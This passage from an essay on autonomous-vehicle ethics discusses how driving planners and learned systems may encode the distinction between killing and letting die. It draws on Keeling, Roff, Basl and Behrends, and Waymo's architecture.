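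The planner has no explicit term for the difference between killing and letting die, but the way it calculates risk can produce that distinction. It calculates each road user's risk only from possible collisions with the AV. If a motorcyclist skids into a crowd without touching the AV, the pedestrians' deaths add nothing to the calculated risk, so nothing in the calculation favors intervening. In Keeling's terms, this is an extreme version of the distinction, in which the deaths that a car allows have no weight. The distinction does not arise at the crossing, because the following car would hit the AV, so the planner counts the passenger's risk in the same way as the pedestrian's.

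This omission was probably not a moral decision, since engineers usually design a planner to keep a car from hitting things, and predicting crashes between other people takes extra work. But it has a moral effect, and defending it would take a moral argument. An empty AV with such a planner would keep clear of a runaway lorry it could safely block, even where society had good reason to require its help. Later planners may have the same limitation. *Ethical Decision-making for Autonomous Driving based on LSTM Trajectory Prediction Network* (2023) builds on this planner and mainly improves its predictions, but keeps the step of choosing the trajectory with the lowest cost.

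### Software that follows no written rules

All these methods assume that somebody writes a penalty or a rule into the software, which engineers call a *top-down* approach. In a *bottom-up* approach, a neural network learns how to drive from data, and no identifiable line of code specifies how bad a killing is. Himmelreich thinks trolley cases suit top-down design but fit poorly with the bottom-up methods that now dominate artificial intelligence. Keeling calls this the *Impossible Deliberation Argument*.

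Some philosophers have used trolley cases to design *collision optimisation algorithms*, which take a description of a crash and return the permissible actions. Derek Leben's version compares everyone's chances of survival and picks the action that gives the worst-off person the best chance. Keeling accepts that this use of trolley cases fails. He thinks cars cannot follow such algorithms, both because the algorithms are top-down and because a car will not know everyone's chances of survival, or even how many people a crash involves.

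Keeling's answer relies on a distinction from debates about utilitarianism. A *criterion of rightness* explains what makes an action right, whereas a *decision procedure* is a method for choosing actions. A utilitarian may believe that the right action is the one with the best consequences and still advise people to be grateful and kind without calculating, because people's calculations are often wrong. Similarly, "killing is harder to justify than letting die" can be part of the standard people use to judge a car's driving, even if the car never applies that standard.

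Keeling wants this standard to inform *value-sensitive design*, in which engineers, philosophers and other affected people examine the moral effects of technical choices as they make them. For a learned system, such a team might run the car through thousands of simulated skids and record how often it kills someone and how often it lets someone die whom it could have saved. If the car rammed riders to prevent minor injuries, the engineers could change the training and test it again. The team would use the number k in its assessment, but the car's software need not contain it. *A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025) is a recent example of research on evaluating a car's trajectories against human reasons.

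This is a good answer to the claim that learned systems make moral principles useless, but Keeling does not say who decides when the team disagrees. A cyclist and a manufacturer may draw different conclusions from the same test results about whether the car rams too readily. Value-sensitive design makes their argument better informed, but they still need a legitimate way to settle it.

The two approaches can also be combined. Geisslinger and colleagues use a neural network to predict how other people will move and a written cost function to choose the trajectory. The objection therefore applies mainly to systems in which one learned model does everything.

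In *The folly of trolleys*, Roff (2018) argues more broadly against trolley cases on technical grounds. She expects AVs to use a *partially observable Markov decision process*, a mathematical model for a system that makes a series of decisions without seeing everything around it. At each step, the system combines its latest observation with what it has learned so far and picks the action with the highest expected reward over time, usually giving later rewards somewhat less weight. One way to train such a system is *reinforcement learning*, in which it tries many actions and receives a reward or penalty for each result.

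In the motorcyclist case, such a car could brake for a fraction of a second, check whether the rider was regaining control, and then choose again, instead of committing to one action at the start. It might also have been driving more slowly from the beginning. A trolley case starts after all the earlier decisions have been made, so it can't show whether one of them was the real mistake.

Roff adds that engineers would have to train a system on trolley-like emergencies hundreds or perhaps thousands of times, and would first have to specify the right response. She considers the exercise a distraction because people do not agree on what that response is. But her point that mathematics cannot supply the right answer also supports Keeling, because somebody has to decide what the system gets rewarded for. Roff herself wants engineers to be open about how they trade one objective against another.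 Designers who assign the same penalty to killing someone and to letting someone die have taken a position on whether the two differ morally.

### The cost of training for emergencies

Even when people agree on a moral principle, that may not mean they should train a car to obey it in every crash. Basl and Behrends imagine two programmers who disagree about which data to train a driving system on. One wants to leave out unavoidable crashes because they are rare, while the other wants to devote half of the data to them because it is extremely important that the car gets them right. The first replies that this could make the car worse at ordinary driving and might even put it into emergencies more often.

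Suppose both programmers want to save as many lives as possible. A fleet has 20 emergencies a year in which an AV must hit either one person or five. Without special training, the AVs hit the five every time and kill 100 people a year, while with it they hit the one and kill 20. If the special training causes more than 80 additional deaths a year in ordinary traffic, the programmers should leave it out. Because they want to save lives, they would then knowingly release a car that sometimes kills five people when it could have killed one.

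Basl and Behrends conclude that designers have to take the principle behind a verdict about a trolley case and apply it to everything the car will do. In their view, the verdict itself does not settle how a car should behave in a similar-looking crash. This fits Keeling's view that trolley cases help to identify what matters, although it means that designers need more steps to get from a case to a car's behavior than his examples suggest.

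The argument applies less obviously to someone who accepts a constraint against killing. They may object that we should not build a car that wrongly kills people in some situations so that it kills fewer people in others, just as a surgeon should not kill one patient to prevent two murders. But unlike the surgeon, the designers have no option that avoids killing, because every version of the software will kill some people. They also don't know who will die when they choose a version. The constraint cannot rule out every version, so even its defenders have to compare how many people each one is likely to kill and how it distributes the risk.

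The argument also assumes that practice in emergencies makes a car worse at ordinary driving, which Basl and Behrends imagine but do not measure. It might do so if the two kinds of example have to share limited training, or it might improve the car's control in both situations. Engineers can test this for a particular system, and they can sometimes avoid the trade-off by handling emergencies in a separate part of the software.

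### Where values enter current systems

Waymo's cars combine the two approaches. Values can enter through the examples and rewards used in training, the automated critic's standards, and the rules in the layer that checks each trajectory. The company's accounts from 2025 and 2026 do not indicate whether it distinguishes between killing and letting die.

A company could include the distinction at several of these points. A rule in the checking layer could reject any trajectory that drives into an uninvolved person to prevent somebody else's crash. The rule would be easy to inspect, but it would need a threshold for small risks, which would be hard to choose. The critic's grade could instead count killing more heavily without forbidding it, though outsiders would find it harder to see how much extra weight it had. Competitors that use one learned model for everything would have to rely mostly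 on training and on tests before release.

Training can also introduce a moral distinction that nobody chose, as the ratings used for *The Ethical Decision Head* may have done. A simulator that penalises only the AV's own collisions would create a bias towards inaction, because the AV would receive no penalty for failing to prevent other deaths. To find this bias, testers would have to record what happens to everyone in the scene, including people the AV never touches.
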